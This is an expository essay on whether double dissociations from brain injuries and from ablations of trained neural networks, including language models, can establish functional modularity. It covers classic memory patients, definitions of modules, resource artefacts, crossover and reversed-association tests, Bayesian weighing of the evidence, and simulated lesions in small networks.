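# Can dissociation evidence establish functional modularity inside neural networks?

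## Double dissociations, ablation and what "module" means

In a double dissociation, one injury to a complex system impairs task A but spares task B, and a different injury impairs B but spares A. Neuropsychologists have used such results from brain injuries since the 1950s as evidence that two abilities depend on separate mechanisms. Researchers who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks now make the same inference. They disable part of a trained network, which they call ablation, and compare how much performance drops on each task.

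Much of the recent work concerns large language models, networks that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran ablations on six of these models, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons that appeared to matter most and tested the model on every other task. Disabling the neurons for one language task cut accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% on average, and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%. Disabling the language neurons also introduced grammatical mistakes but left reasoning largely intact, while disabling the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop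 the same modular organisation as the human brain.

Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a pattern of selective damage can show and on what "module" means, which psychologists and philosophers have debated for decades. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a double dissociation as their test of functional modularity, and they expect networks that pass it to allow targeted intervention on specific computations. Anyone who wants to remove one ability from a model and keep the rest needs to know how reliable the test is.

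### Teuber's argument

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, while discussing what the temporal lobes do. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, separates two questions that this finding leaves open. The localisation question is whether visual discrimination depends on the temporal lobes and not on other areas. The dedication question is whether the temporal lobes serve only visual discrimination.

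One way to approach the second question is to give the same patients a different task. Suppose they can't tell objects apart by sight but can by touch. Teuber thought this result, a single dissociation, was insufficient, because both kinds of discrimination might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual kind more vulnerable to damage there. He called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

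The worry had an experimental basis in Karl Lashley's 1930 report on maze learning in rats. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its habit of running a complex maze, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived losses of up to 50%. A rat that had lost 30% of its cortex would therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one, showing what looks like a clean dissociation even though nothing in the result points to separate tissue for the two mazes.

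Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who fails the tactile task and passes the visual one. This patient's success on the visual task suggests that the area needed for visual discrimination does not include the site of the second injury. Failure on the tactile task suggests that the first patient did not keep touch merely because it is harder to disrupt. Together, the two cases support the view that each task depends on an area that the other does not need.

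Teuber called the double dissociation necessary for "conclusive proof", but Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that it does not prove separate mechanisms with logical certainty. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: separate mechanisms would account for the two patients well, but other explanations remain possible. Some double dissociations are resource artefacts, which arise when two tasks depend differently on the same system. This is one reason to prefer the stricter crossover pattern, where patient A does better than patient B on one task and worse on the other.

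Teuber's definition required the two patients to have injuries in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who care more about how the mind is organised than where its functions are located in the brain, now usually require only opposite patterns of performance. Ablation studies are closer to Teuber's definition, because the experimenter chooses exactly where to do the damage.

### Two memory patients

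The best-known double dissociation involves two patients known by their initials, HM and KF. HM was 29 when surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Scoville and Milner (1957) reported in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* that he lost the ability to form new long-term memories, and the loss was permanent.

HM's short-term memory survived. Davies reports that his digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat back immediately, was six forward and five backward. Baddeley (2021), in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, describes another patient with the same kind of amnesia. He doubted a colleague's remark that such patients forget at once if interrupted, so the two of them improvised a test. They found that the patient forgot over short intervals at the normal rate, despite her dense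 amnesia.

KF had the reverse problem. In *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, Warrington and Shallice (1969) studied this 28-year-old man eleven years after a motorcycle accident damaged the left side of his brain. His digit span was two at best, and on some trials one or none. But he scored 14.5 on a test of learning pairs of words, against an average of 15.72 for people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven attempts, while healthy volunteers took nine on average, and he still recalled seven of the ten two months later.

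A poor digit span does not by itself show a poor short-term memory, and Warrington and Shallice spent most of their effort testing other explanations. To check whether KF heard the items properly, they read out lists of 20 numbers or letters at one per second and asked him to tap whenever he heard a particular one. He made two errors across eight lists. To check whether he had trouble speaking the answers, they let him point to written digits instead, and his accuracy did not improve. The number of items he had to hold in mind did predict his failures.

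Two details complicate the usual summary of KF's case. He had other difficulties, including halting speech and the spelling of a six-year-old, so the dissociation holds between particular measures of memory rather than between one lost function and an otherwise intact mind. The deficit was also narrower than "short-term memory" suggests. KF correctly repeated 12 of 20 pairs of digits that he heard, but 19 of 20 pairs that he saw. Without the test on visual material, there would have been no reason to put "auditory" in the paper's title. A selective deficit shows impaired performance on certain tasks, but identifying the function behind those tasks takes further experiments.

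Together the two patients counted against the leading theory of the time, in which information reaches long-term memory by passing through a short-term store. The version that Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published in 1968 became so standard that psychologists called it the "modal model". HM's case was compatible with the theory, since long-term memory might need everything that short-term memory needs plus something more, which the surgery might have removed. KF's case was a serious problem, because if new memories must pass through the short-term store, a man with almost no such store should learn almost nothing. Tim Shallice later recalled telling Elizabeth Warrington, when he first heard about the case, that it was "theoretically impossible".

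Baddeley adds that the short-term store in the modal model also served as a general workspace for thinking. Patients whose store was badly damaged should therefore have had wide-ranging trouble in everyday life, but they did not. The evidence shifted support towards models with at least one route into long-term memory that bypasses the store for spoken words and digits.

KF's case alone was enough to challenge a model in which all learning goes through the short-term store. But it would not have shown that the two kinds of memory have separate machinery, because digit span might just have been the more fragile ability. HM's case makes that explanation much harder to defend, because he had a normal span but a severe loss of new learning.

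### From two patients to the normal mind

Psychologists studied HM and KF, who both had brain damage, to draw conclusions about uninjured people. Davies sets out three assumptions that support this inference.

The first is modularity in a loose sense, meaning that the normal mind consists of somewhat independent components that each make their own contribution. The second is subtractivity. Brain damage can remove or impair components and the connections between them, but it cannot add new ones. An investigator can therefore treat KF's memory as a normal memory with something missing. Patients' workarounds are compatible with subtractivity as long as they reuse existing components. The third assumption, universality, is that all normal minds share one architecture. People may differ in how well a component works, but not in whether they have it. Without universality, HM and KF might always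 have had differently organised memories, and their opposite deficits would not be evidence about any single system.

If an investigator already assumes modularity, that is, that the mind has components, a double dissociation helps to decide which components there are. It is a much weaker test of whether there are components at all, which is often what is in dispute for a neural network. Whether the assumptions of subtractivity and universality carry over to networks is a separate question.

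Some neuropsychologists rejected the reasoning even for patients. Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, objects that strong dissociations are rare and may be statistical aberrations. Investigators pass over many patients with mild, mixed deficits and build theories on the few striking cases. Goldberg also thinks that universality is probably false, and offers himself as an example. He was a native Russian speaker who moved to the United States as a young adult. When tired, he would lose English words for household utensils but keep the abstract vocabulary, and in Russian the pattern was reversed. A stroke might turn these quirks into a striking dissociation with no significance for anyone else's brain. Goldberg compares brain damage to a flood over uneven ground, which covers the valleys and leaves the peaks dry. In his own view, functions shade into one another across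 the cortex.

Goldberg concedes that a single case is important when the prevailing belief is that such a case cannot exist. The modal model implied that a case like KF could not exist, so one patient could be strong evidence against it. The positive claim, that everyone's memory has the same two separable systems, needs more than one patient of each kind. Shallice and Warrington later found the pattern in a small group of patients with left-hemisphere injuries, which makes it less likely that it was peculiar to KF.

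### The parts of a network

An artificial neural network consists of simple processing elements called units, or neurons, which usually form a series of layers. Each unit outputs a single number. In the basic design that Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes, a unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a fixed function *f*:

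output of unit *i* = *f*(*w*ᵢ₁*x*₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ᵢ)

Here the *x*'s are the incoming numbers, the *w*'s are the weights on the connections, and *b* is a constant called the bias. Training makes many small adjustments to the weights and biases, each of which reduces the network's error on examples. Nobody assigns jobs to individual units, so any division of labour results from training and the network's overall design.

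Most language models use a design called the transformer. A typical transformer layer has two main parts. The attention heads combine information from different positions in the text, so the model can, for example, use a subject when processing a verb several words later. The feed-forward part, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then processes each position separately. The neurons that Han and colleagues disabled were in the MLPs.

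Researchers can ablate a unit by setting its output to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on some other input. They can also delete weights. These are all interventions, unlike recording which units are active during a task. A unit may respond strongly to grammatical errors, for example, without the network relying on it to avoid them. Saha and colleagues complain that researchers have often judged modularity by such response preferences when the question requires causal tests.

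An ablation can target a subspace, meaning a set of directions in a layer's activity, instead of a set of units. In an invented example, a layer has two units with outputs 3 and 1, task A depends on their sum (4), and task B depends on their difference (2). Setting the first unit to zero changes the sum to 1 and the difference to −1, so both tasks are impaired. Ablating the second unit also impairs both. An experimenter who ablated only units would conclude that A and B are inseparable. Removing the activity along the "sum" direction, however, changes the outputs to 1 and −1. The sum is then 0 but the difference is still 2, so task A loses the information it depends on while task B is unaffected.

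Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and the useful directions are not known in advance, so Saha and colleagues search for them with an optimisation procedure. They argue that many networks with no specialised units still have separable subspaces, and they describe these modules as rotated away from the axes that individual units define. A failure to find a double dissociation among units therefore does not show that none exists. However, a wider search over directions is also more likely to find some intervention that produces the desired pattern.

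### What counts as a module

The most influential account of modules in psychology comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features that Fodor thought typical of modules, including innateness, fixed neural wiring, fast and automatic operation, and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. The most important is informational encapsulation, which means that the system cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind while it processes an input. Visual illusions are the standard illustration. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system cannot use that knowledge.

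Fodor treated modularity as a matter of degree, so a system could count as modular if it had most of the features on his list to some interesting extent. Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, proposed a simpler definition, that a cognitive system is modular if and only if it is domain-specific. This means roughly that it deals with a restricted subject matter, such as faces or sentences. Whether each proposed module is innate or has the other features then becomes a question to investigate.

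Domain specificity and encapsulation are easily confused. Samuels (2026) explains in *Modularity* that domain specificity restricts which inputs a mechanism can process, while encapsulation restricts what information it can use once processing has begun. A person's face-recognition system that accepted only faces, but used everything the person knew about who was likely to be in the room, would be domain-specific but not encapsulated.

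A double dissociation is better evidence for some parts of these definitions than for others. It most directly supports what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls functional dissociability, meaning that a system can be damaged with little or no effect on others, which is close to one item on Fodor's list. Selective damage gives no information about speed or innateness, and little about encapsulation, because two systems that constantly exchange information may still fail separately. The abilities studied in language models come from training, so they are poor candidates for innateness anyway. Coltheart's definition is easier to apply to these models, but it requires tests across a range of subject matter, and two tasks are a small sample.

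Work on neural networks adds a distinction between structural modularity, meaning divisions in how a network is built, and functional modularity, meaning divisions in what its parts do. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, is structurally modular because its designers provide many subnetworks and a routing step that sends each piece of text to a few of them. Functional modularity may emerge in a network designed without divisions, as Han and colleagues report, and a network with built-in divisions may not use them in any orderly way. Researchers who find structurally separate parts therefore still have to test what each one contributes.

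### Three claims of rising strength

Much of the disagreement over ablation results comes from using "modular" for claims of very different strength. Three are worth keeping apart.

The weakest is separability. Two functions are separable if one intervention impairs the first and spares the second, and another does the opposite. Saha and colleagues call a network functionally modular when ablating each of two subspaces selectively impairs one computation and preserves the other. By the definitions here, that result establishes separability. This causal finding may be enough for some practical uses, but it does not show what else the ablated subspaces contribute to.

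A part of a network is specialised if it contributes mainly to one function, including on tasks that weren't used to find it. Neurons that matter for two-digit addition might be arithmetic neurons, or they might handle any question that ends in a number, and only testing them on further tasks can show which. Han and colleagues do some of this by selecting neurons on one task and measuring the damage on 45 others. KF's case has some of the same breadth, since he failed with spoken digits, letters, words and sentences but passed several quite different tests of long-term learning.

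Functional modularity in the strong sense requires that distinct parts carry out distinct computations and also that they interact only in limited ways. Damaging one part at a time provides weak evidence for limited interaction, because it shows what happens when a part is missing but little about how the parts interact when all of them are present.

The memory patients illustrate the gap. Baddeley describes a later patient, PV, who had a very pure short-term memory deficit after a stroke and, like KF, a normal long-term memory on standard tests. PV learned pairs of familiar words in her native Italian as quickly as healthy volunteers did. But when she was asked to learn eight Russian words, she had learned none by the time every volunteer had learned them all. Baddeley and his collaborators concluded that the short-term store for speech sounds helps people learn new words. Long-term learning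 can therefore depend heavily on this store in one task even though it survives the store's loss in another, and it took a new task, chosen with a theory in mind, to reveal the dependence.

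## What a pattern of deficits can rule out

A double dissociation counts against any kind of system that could not have produced it, just as KF's case counted against the modal model of memory. It is compatible with all other kinds. Simple arithmetic is enough to tell some of these systems apart, without data from a real brain or network.

### One system with one resource

The simplest alternative to two separate mechanisms is one system that performs both tasks. Such a system can be modelled as having a resource, such as a stock of working neurons, that equals 1 when the system is healthy and falls towards 0 with damage. Following Tim Shallice's 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*, Davies adds the condition that losing some of the resource never improves performance. The relationship between resource and performance can differ from task to task, which makes resource artefacts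 possible.

Single dissociations arise easily in such a system, as with Lashley's simple and complex mazes. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, compare running with walking. Many people who walk normally can hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs and lungs. Presumably nobody can run but not walk, since an injury that left too little capacity for walking would also leave too little for running. A second patient with the opposite pattern would therefore seem to rule out a shared system, but that depends on what "opposite" means.

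Suppose that performance on Task I stays at 100% until the resource falls to 0.4, then drops linearly to zero at 0.2. Performance on Task II, in percent, is always 100 times the resource.

| Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 (patient A) | 100 | 60 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.22 (patient B) | 10 | 22 |

Patient A, with a moderate injury, does better on Task I than on Task II, while Patient B, with a severe injury, shows the reverse. These opposite dissociations arise from different amounts of damage to one resource in a single system. Reserves protect performance on Task I at first, but it collapses once they are gone, so the performance curves for the two tasks cross at 0.25.

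Bullinaria calls this pattern a weak double dissociation. The weakness becomes obvious on comparing the two patients with each other, because A is better than B at both tasks. Davies therefore separates two definitions:

- **Within patients (DD1):** A performs Task I significantly better than Task II, and B performs Task II significantly better than Task I.
- **Between patients (DD2, or crossover):** A performs Task I significantly better than B does, and B performs Task II significantly better than A does.

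A single resource can produce the first pattern but never the second. If A beats B on Task I, A must have more of the resource, because an equal or smaller amount could not give a higher score. A's score on Task II must then be at least as high as B's, so B cannot beat A there.

The proof's only assumption about the shape of either curve is that it never rises with damage. Another advantage of crossover is that it compares scores only within a task. DD1 compares scores on different tasks, so a harsher marking scheme for Task II could create or remove the pattern. Changing the marking scheme doesn't affect a crossover as long as the patients stay in the same order.

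Many neuropsychologists also require each patient's better score to fall within the normal range, which Shallice calls a classical dissociation. Patient B, at 22%, would not qualify. If scores were perfectly accurate, this requirement would guarantee a crossover, but real scores contain error. Suppose 90 is the lowest normal score on both tasks, and two patients have different amounts of damage to the same system but the same true ability on Task II, right at the cut-off. One scores 99 on Task I and 89 on Task II, and the other scores 50 and 91. By these scores, the first patient is impaired only on Task II and the second only on Task I, but the crossover depends on a two-point difference on Task II that could easily be chance. Davies concludes that significant differences between the patients on both tasks are crucial, while the normal-range requirement matters less.

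### Crossover without separate modules

A crossover rules out a single system with a single resource. Two completely separate systems would explain it, but so would several other arrangements.

The two tasks might share most of their machinery. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines mechanisms that overlap entirely except for one tiny component specific to each task. Damage to one or other of these components produces an extreme double dissociation. Similarly, because of food allergies, one person can eat peanuts but not prawns and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. This doesn't imply that people digest the two foods with separate systems. The double dissociation shows that some process differs between the foods, but not how small that process is compared with everything they have in common.

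A crossover can also occur when no component is specific to either task. Suppose a system has two parts, with resource levels *m*₁ and *m*₂ that both equal 1 in a healthy system:

Task I = 100(0.8*m*₁ + 0.2*m*₂)

Task II = 100(0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₂)

An injury that cuts *m*₁ from 1 to 0.25 gives scores of 40 on Task I and 85 on Task II. An injury that cuts *m*₂ by the same amount gives 85 on Task I and 40 on Task II. The crossover is large and symmetrical, though both tasks use both parts. Injury to each part produces a resource artefact, with the first lowering Task I more and the second lowering Task II more.

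A much smaller imbalance between the parts would still produce a crossover, though with a smaller gap between the scores. If each task drew 55% of its performance from one part and 45% from the other, the same injuries would give scores of about 59 and 66, then 66 and 59. If each task depended entirely on a different part, the first injury would have given scores of 25 and 100. In the original example, the evidence against exclusive modules is therefore the 15 points lost on the "spared" task, which a researcher might well dismiss as minor.

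Even a perfect score on the spared task would not show that the task can be done without the damaged module, because performance need not decline smoothly as damage increases. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) imagines a system with two modules that are both involved in naming every shape. The first handles rectangles more easily, and the second handles ovals more easily. Mild damage to the first module leaves the naming of rectangles intact but abolishes the naming of ovals, while mild damage to the second does the reverse. Yet if naming either shape requires both modules, destroying either one would abolish both abilities. Glymour concludes that such a result supports the existence of two distinct modules, one involved in each ability. It does not show that either ability could do without the other's module.

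Chater describes another way the same pattern can arise, even when two tasks normally rely on the same parts to the same extent. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both use the legs and the right hand. A person who injures the right hand cannot write but can pick fruit with the left. A person who injures the legs can write from a chair but cannot pick fruit. An observer who could not see bodies might infer that writing depends on one system and fruit-picking on another, but the tasks differ only in which parts have a substitute.

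Shallice gives an example of a double dissociation with no relevant modules. One patient sees perfectly at 9° from the centre of gaze but is blind at 15°, and another has the reverse problem. This is about as clear as a double dissociation can be. But the brain cells that process the two positions do the same kind of work in different places on one continuous map, so it makes little sense to assign them to different subsystems. The two functions are separable, since different injuries impair them independently, but they are not functionally modular, because they don't involve distinct computations. Bullinaria reports that Shallice's list of non-modular systems that can produce dissociations when damaged includes overlapping processing regions and coupled systems as well as topographic maps of this kind.

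### Damage that does more than subtract

The proof about crossover assumes that damage takes away something that helps both tasks. A single quantity can produce a crossover if raising it helps one task and harms the other.

Suppose that people listen for faint tones and report whether they heard one. A healthy listener's threshold for saying yes is low enough to detect the tones and high enough to avoid false alarms during silence. An injury that raises the threshold causes missed tones but no false alarms, and an injury that lowers it causes false alarms but no missed tones. Each patient has one intact ability and one impaired ability, yet the two patients differ only in where a single threshold is set.

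Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argued that the usual reasoning is flawed, partly because a single process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They proposed a stricter test called reversed association, and Kadlec and van Rooij formalized its logic in *Beyond Existence*. The researcher compares scores on two tasks across several conditions, such as different patients or ablations. The test requires both scores to change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair.

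If both scores depend on one quantity *p*, and each score either only rises or only falls as *p* increases, then a graph of one score against the other must rise throughout or fall throughout. In a reversed association the graph does both, so a single process of this kind can't explain it. This holds whether *p* helps or harms either task. In the listening example, a third person, whose damaged hearing leads them to miss more tones and raise more false alarms than the healthy listener, would complete the pattern. Differences in threshold alone could not then explain all of the results.

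The two-part system with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 passes this test without more patients, because a healthy system scores 100 on both tasks, each patient does worse on both, and the patients differ from each other in opposite directions on the two tasks. A perfect double dissociation does not pass by itself. If each patient's spared score equals the healthy score, no pair of conditions shows both scores changing in the same direction. A small loss on the spared task can therefore help exclude a single process, even though it also suggests the tasks share some machinery.

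Kadlec and van Rooij then ask what a reversed association shows beyond the existence of two processes. They compare one single-process model with six two-process models, which differ in whether the tasks share neither process, one or both, and in whether one process determines the other. If each task score only rises or only falls as each process increases, a reversed association excludes only the single-process model. Stricter assumptions also exclude some of the models in which one process determines the other, but a model in which both tasks use both processes remains possible under every set of assumptions they consider.

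The test also does not show that the two processes vary independently, although Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that it did. Kadlec and van Rooij offer a counterexample in which the first process completely determines the second: *p*₂ = −*p*₁². The score on Task I is the sum of the two, *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on Task II always rises with *p*₁, both scores rise when *p*₁ goes from 0.1 to 0.4. When *p*₁ goes from 0.6 to 0.9, Task II improves while Task I gets worse. This is a reversed association, even though changing one process always changes the other.

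Some damage does not consist of raising or lowering a quantity. Chater and Ganis tested the usual inference on a system whose design they knew completely, a "flip-flop", which is the kind of circuit that stores one bit in a computer's memory. They described it as performing two tasks on a stream of the letters "a" and "b": repetition, in which it outputs each letter as it arrives, and rehearsal, in which it holds one letter and keeps producing it. They worked through the possible lesions, which included cutting wires and fixing the output of individual components. Five lesions abolished only repetition, nine only rehearsal, and 16 both.

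The circuit consists of seven simple logic gates, and no group of them serves just one task. The closest thing to a higher-level division is between the gates that let the input through and those that store it, and both tasks involve both groups. Someone who took the double dissociation at face value would naturally infer a repetition module, a rehearsal module and a shared component that switches between them, none of which exist in the circuit. They would probably also reject the division into input and storage gates, which is the description nearest to the truth.

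Chater and Ganis trace the error to the idea that damage only reduces a component's capacity. Damage can make a gate with two binary inputs compute any of 16 functions. Two faults may be equally severe, leaving the gate correct equally often, but affect the two tasks very differently.

Two of the lesions in the example made the circuit alternate endlessly between "a" and "b" during rehearsal, and one of those two also made it output the opposite of each letter during repetition. The three-component model could not explain this behaviour. An investigator who recorded only success and failure would have missed this evidence, but one who studied the kinds of error, as neuropsychologists often do, would have had some reason to doubt the model.

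### What patient data can identify

Glymour asked more generally which structures any method could recover from patients' deficits. He represents a theory of the mind as a diagram in which arrows lead from inputs, through hidden modules, to responses. Injuries delete modules or arrows, and each ability is either normal or lost. He assumes that all healthy people have the same diagram, that an ability is lost if any pathway it needs is missing, and that every possible injury eventually occurs in some patient. A method succeeds if it eventually settles permanently on the right diagram, even if the investigator never knows for certain that it has.

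Under these generous assumptions, deficits can reveal a good deal. Glymour's main example has two inputs, say heard and printed words, and two responses, say speech and writing, which give four abilities. If all four depend on one central module, no patient can lose just one of them. A woman who can repeat spoken words, take dictation and copy print has both inputs, both responses and the central module working, so she should be able to read aloud. If she can't, the diagram with a single central module is wrong.

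Glymour agrees with the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza that the important evidence is which ability profiles occur, not whether some pair of patients qualifies as a "double dissociation". The woman's profile is informative by itself because one of the candidate diagrams excludes it. Some differences are still undetectable. For example, a chain of modules that always work together produces the same deficits as one module.

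Identifying modules from deficits is much harder if damage can be partial and some abilities demand more of a module than others. Slight damage to a single centre might then abolish only reading aloud, if that were the most demanding of the four abilities, and the woman's profile would fit the diagram it previously refuted. Glymour calls this kind of identification "hopeless" on these assumptions alone. He does not think the field is in vain, but he argues that its conclusions will depend almost entirely on good evidence about how demanding each ability is. Patients rarely provide that evidence, because researchers cannot control the size or location of their injuries. An experimenter with an artificial network can damage the same part by degrees and measure how quickly performance on each task declines.

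Glymour discusses a proposal by Jeffrey Bub and Daniel Bub that would avoid much of the uncertainty. If every internal module had some input and response specific to it, deficits would identify the whole structure. Glymour accepts that this seems correct but considers the proposal "extraordinarily optimistic".

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone argue that inferring modules from double dissociations assumes modularity from the start. Researchers look for pure cases, meaning patients who have lost one module and nothing else. But what counts as pure depends on which modules a theory proposes, so competing theories exclude patients by different criteria, and the list of criteria keeps growing. The search for purer cases also turns up finer dissociations, which lead researchers to divide their modules further. Using reading as their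 main example, Van Orden and his co-authors argue that neither process converges on a stable answer.

The objection has force in KF's case, because narrowing the description of his deficit to auditory verbal material could be either progress or the start of endless subdivision. A possible reply is that a narrower module is more convincing if it helps explain results on new tasks, such as PV's failure to learn Russian words.

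Chater thinks that double dissociation is unreliable as a general way to discover mental structure, but that particular deficits can still constrain theories. Even a single dissociation can be strong evidence against whole classes of model if they cannot reproduce it. For instance, people with phonological dyslexia can still largely read familiar words but have trouble with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading. Chater would judge each case on its merits, alongside experimental and computational evidence.

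### Weighing the explanations

Shallice is a target of several of these arguments, although he had made some of them himself. He devised the visual-field example, and he complained in his 1988 book that researchers had begun to treat explanations in terms of separate subsystems as "almost having the force of a logical inference". Shallice (1991), in *Precis of From neuropsychology to mental structure*, acknowledges further sources of error. For example, patients may have differed from one another before their injuries, or their mental functions may have reorganised afterwards. He argues that large dissociations, and those with one score in the normal range, reduce these risks. He also points out that theories based on patients had converged with theories based on healthy people in well-studied areas, including short-term memory, reading and visual perception, which he thinks strongly suggests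 that such artefacts are not a critical problem.

Davies denies that neuropsychology ever depended on a special rule of logic. A theory that explains some evidence always goes beyond it, so the evidence can never guarantee that the theory is true. Psychologists accept this about other kinds of data, and Davies notes that there are no papers called "Reaction times don't mean much". If the argument has always been an inference to the best explanation, a counterexample such as the two-part system adds a rival explanation to weigh against the original, but does not defeat the argument.

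Bayes' theorem gives one way to describe the competition. Let *M* be a modular account, *N* a non-modular account and *D* the observed double dissociation. Then:

P(*M* | *D*) / P(*N* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *M*) / P(*D* | *N*)] × [P(*M*) / P(*N*)]

The last fraction is the relative probability of the two accounts before the finding, and the left-hand side is their relative probability afterwards. The fraction in square brackets after the equals sign is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the finding is if the modular account is true than if the other account is. A ratio of 1 means the finding makes no difference, however closely it matches what the modular account predicts.

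Davies works through an imaginary brain with just two locations. He supposes that if a single system performs both tasks, two patients will show a double dissociation with probability 0.001. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to be spread throughout the brain or confined to separate locations. When they are spread out, the probability is still 0.001. When they have separate locations, it is 0.1 for patients with injuries in different places and zero for patients with injuries in the same place. If we don't know where the injuries are, the average probability for two systems is 0.0255, which gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5 in favor of two systems. If we know the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5.

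The improvement depends on each system occupying the same location in both patients. If the locations were as likely to be swapped as to match, knowing the injury sites would add nothing, and the ratio would remain 25.5. Neuropsychologists have to assume that brains are similar enough to make a swap unlikely. Researchers who make two ablations in copies of the same trained network avoid the problem, because the copies are identical before the damage.

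A ratio of 25.5 in its favour can still leave the modular account less probable than its rival. If the odds against it were 100 to 1 beforehand, they would be about 4 to 1 afterwards. Davies's example also shows why the absence of a double dissociation is weak evidence against modules. Two systems may have distinct functions but be so physically intermingled that every injury affects both. A modular account makes a double dissociation likely only if it also implies that the modules can be damaged separately.

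The likelihood ratio is large when the finding is likely under the modular account and unlikely under the non-modular one, so its size depends on which non-modular account is used. A single resource that only declines with damage could almost never produce a crossover except through measurement error, so the ratio against that account is very large. Against a system with two shared parts that the tasks use unequally, the ratio may be close to 1, because such a system would also produce a crossover. To distinguish exclusive modules from unequal sharing, a researcher would need to know how much performance on the spared task fell, and whether the network can still do that task when the damaged part is removed entirely.

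The ratio also depends on how the researcher found the two cases. Davies cites a simulation by Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow, who made 13,720 damaged copies of a single-route network. By a strict criterion, 126 copies showed one dissociation and only one showed the reverse. Two copies chosen at random would therefore form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million, so finding one this way could be very strong evidence against a single route. The evidence is much weaker if the researcher searches the whole collection for a matching pair. If the rarer dissociation occurs once in 13,720 cases on average, a search of that size will find at least one about 63% of the time. No probability can exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio in favour of modules could then be at most about 1.6. An ablation study that searches thousands of units or directions for a dissociation is more like this search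 than like choosing two copies at random. To interpret its result, a researcher would need to know how often the same search succeeds in a network without modules.

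## Simulated lesions in small networks

Long before large language models, researchers trained small networks on two tasks, damaged them, and looked for double dissociations. They called the damage "lesions", by analogy with brain injuries. Most of these networks had one layer of hidden units between the input and output units, and learned both tasks at once. Because no designer built modules into such a network, a double dissociation in it might come from a division of labour that emerged during training, or from which connections the researcher happened to cut.

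### Units that act as modules

C. C. Wood in 1978 and G. Sartori in 1988 trained very small networks to associate patterns, and both found effects that looked like dissociations. Shallice objected that learned associations are not independent tasks, and that in such a small network a single unit or connection can be crucial to the whole system. In his 1988 book he wrote that nobody had yet suggested that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation "within a properly distributed network", one that spreads its work over so many units that no single unit matters much.

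Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked more closely at how small networks fail. One of their networks had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. For 224 of the 256 possible inputs, the correct output was a copy of the input. For the other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, the network had to copy the input but flip the last three digits. Bullinaria and Chater called the first group "rule" items and the second "sub-rule" items. These were some of the strongest dissociations they found in this network:

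| Damage | Errors on rule items | Errors on sub-rule items |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale all weights equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Add noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Cut one input connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Cut another input connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a nearly perfect crossover, and each lesion cut a single connection. Rescaling all the weights, which affects the whole network evenly, impaired only the sub-rule items.

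Bullinaria and Chater did not take the crossover as evidence of two modules. The network had about twice as many hidden units as the problem required, but a few units and connections still strongly influenced the outputs. The researchers could find no function that these parts performed on their own, and certainly not the one the dissociation suggested. Some errors on sub-rule items even affected digits that the network only had to copy.

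They also checked how often dissociations appear by chance. In networks with completely random weights, about half the output digits should be wrong on both kinds of item. A chi-squared test, which checks for differences between error rates, should then find a difference at the 0.001 level about 10 times in 10,000. It found one 293 times, probably because the test assumes that errors are independent, while all of a network's errors come from the same set of weights. With a different task, based on whether the number of 1s was odd or even, dissociations were rarer than the test predicted. The right baseline therefore depends on the task, and a standard significance test may not provide it.

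### Larger networks

Bullinaria reports that when he and Chater moved to larger networks in 1995, only single dissociations remained. He shows this in a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. It learned two sets of 100 regular items, whose outputs rearranged the input digits consistently, and two sets of 10 irregular items, whose outputs were random. During training, one regular set and one irregular set appeared 20 times as often as the other two.

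Bullinaria then damaged the network by removing hidden units at random, removing connections at random, shrinking all the weights, or adding noise to them. With every method, regular items survived more damage than irregular items of the same frequency, and frequent items survived more than rare items of the same regularity.

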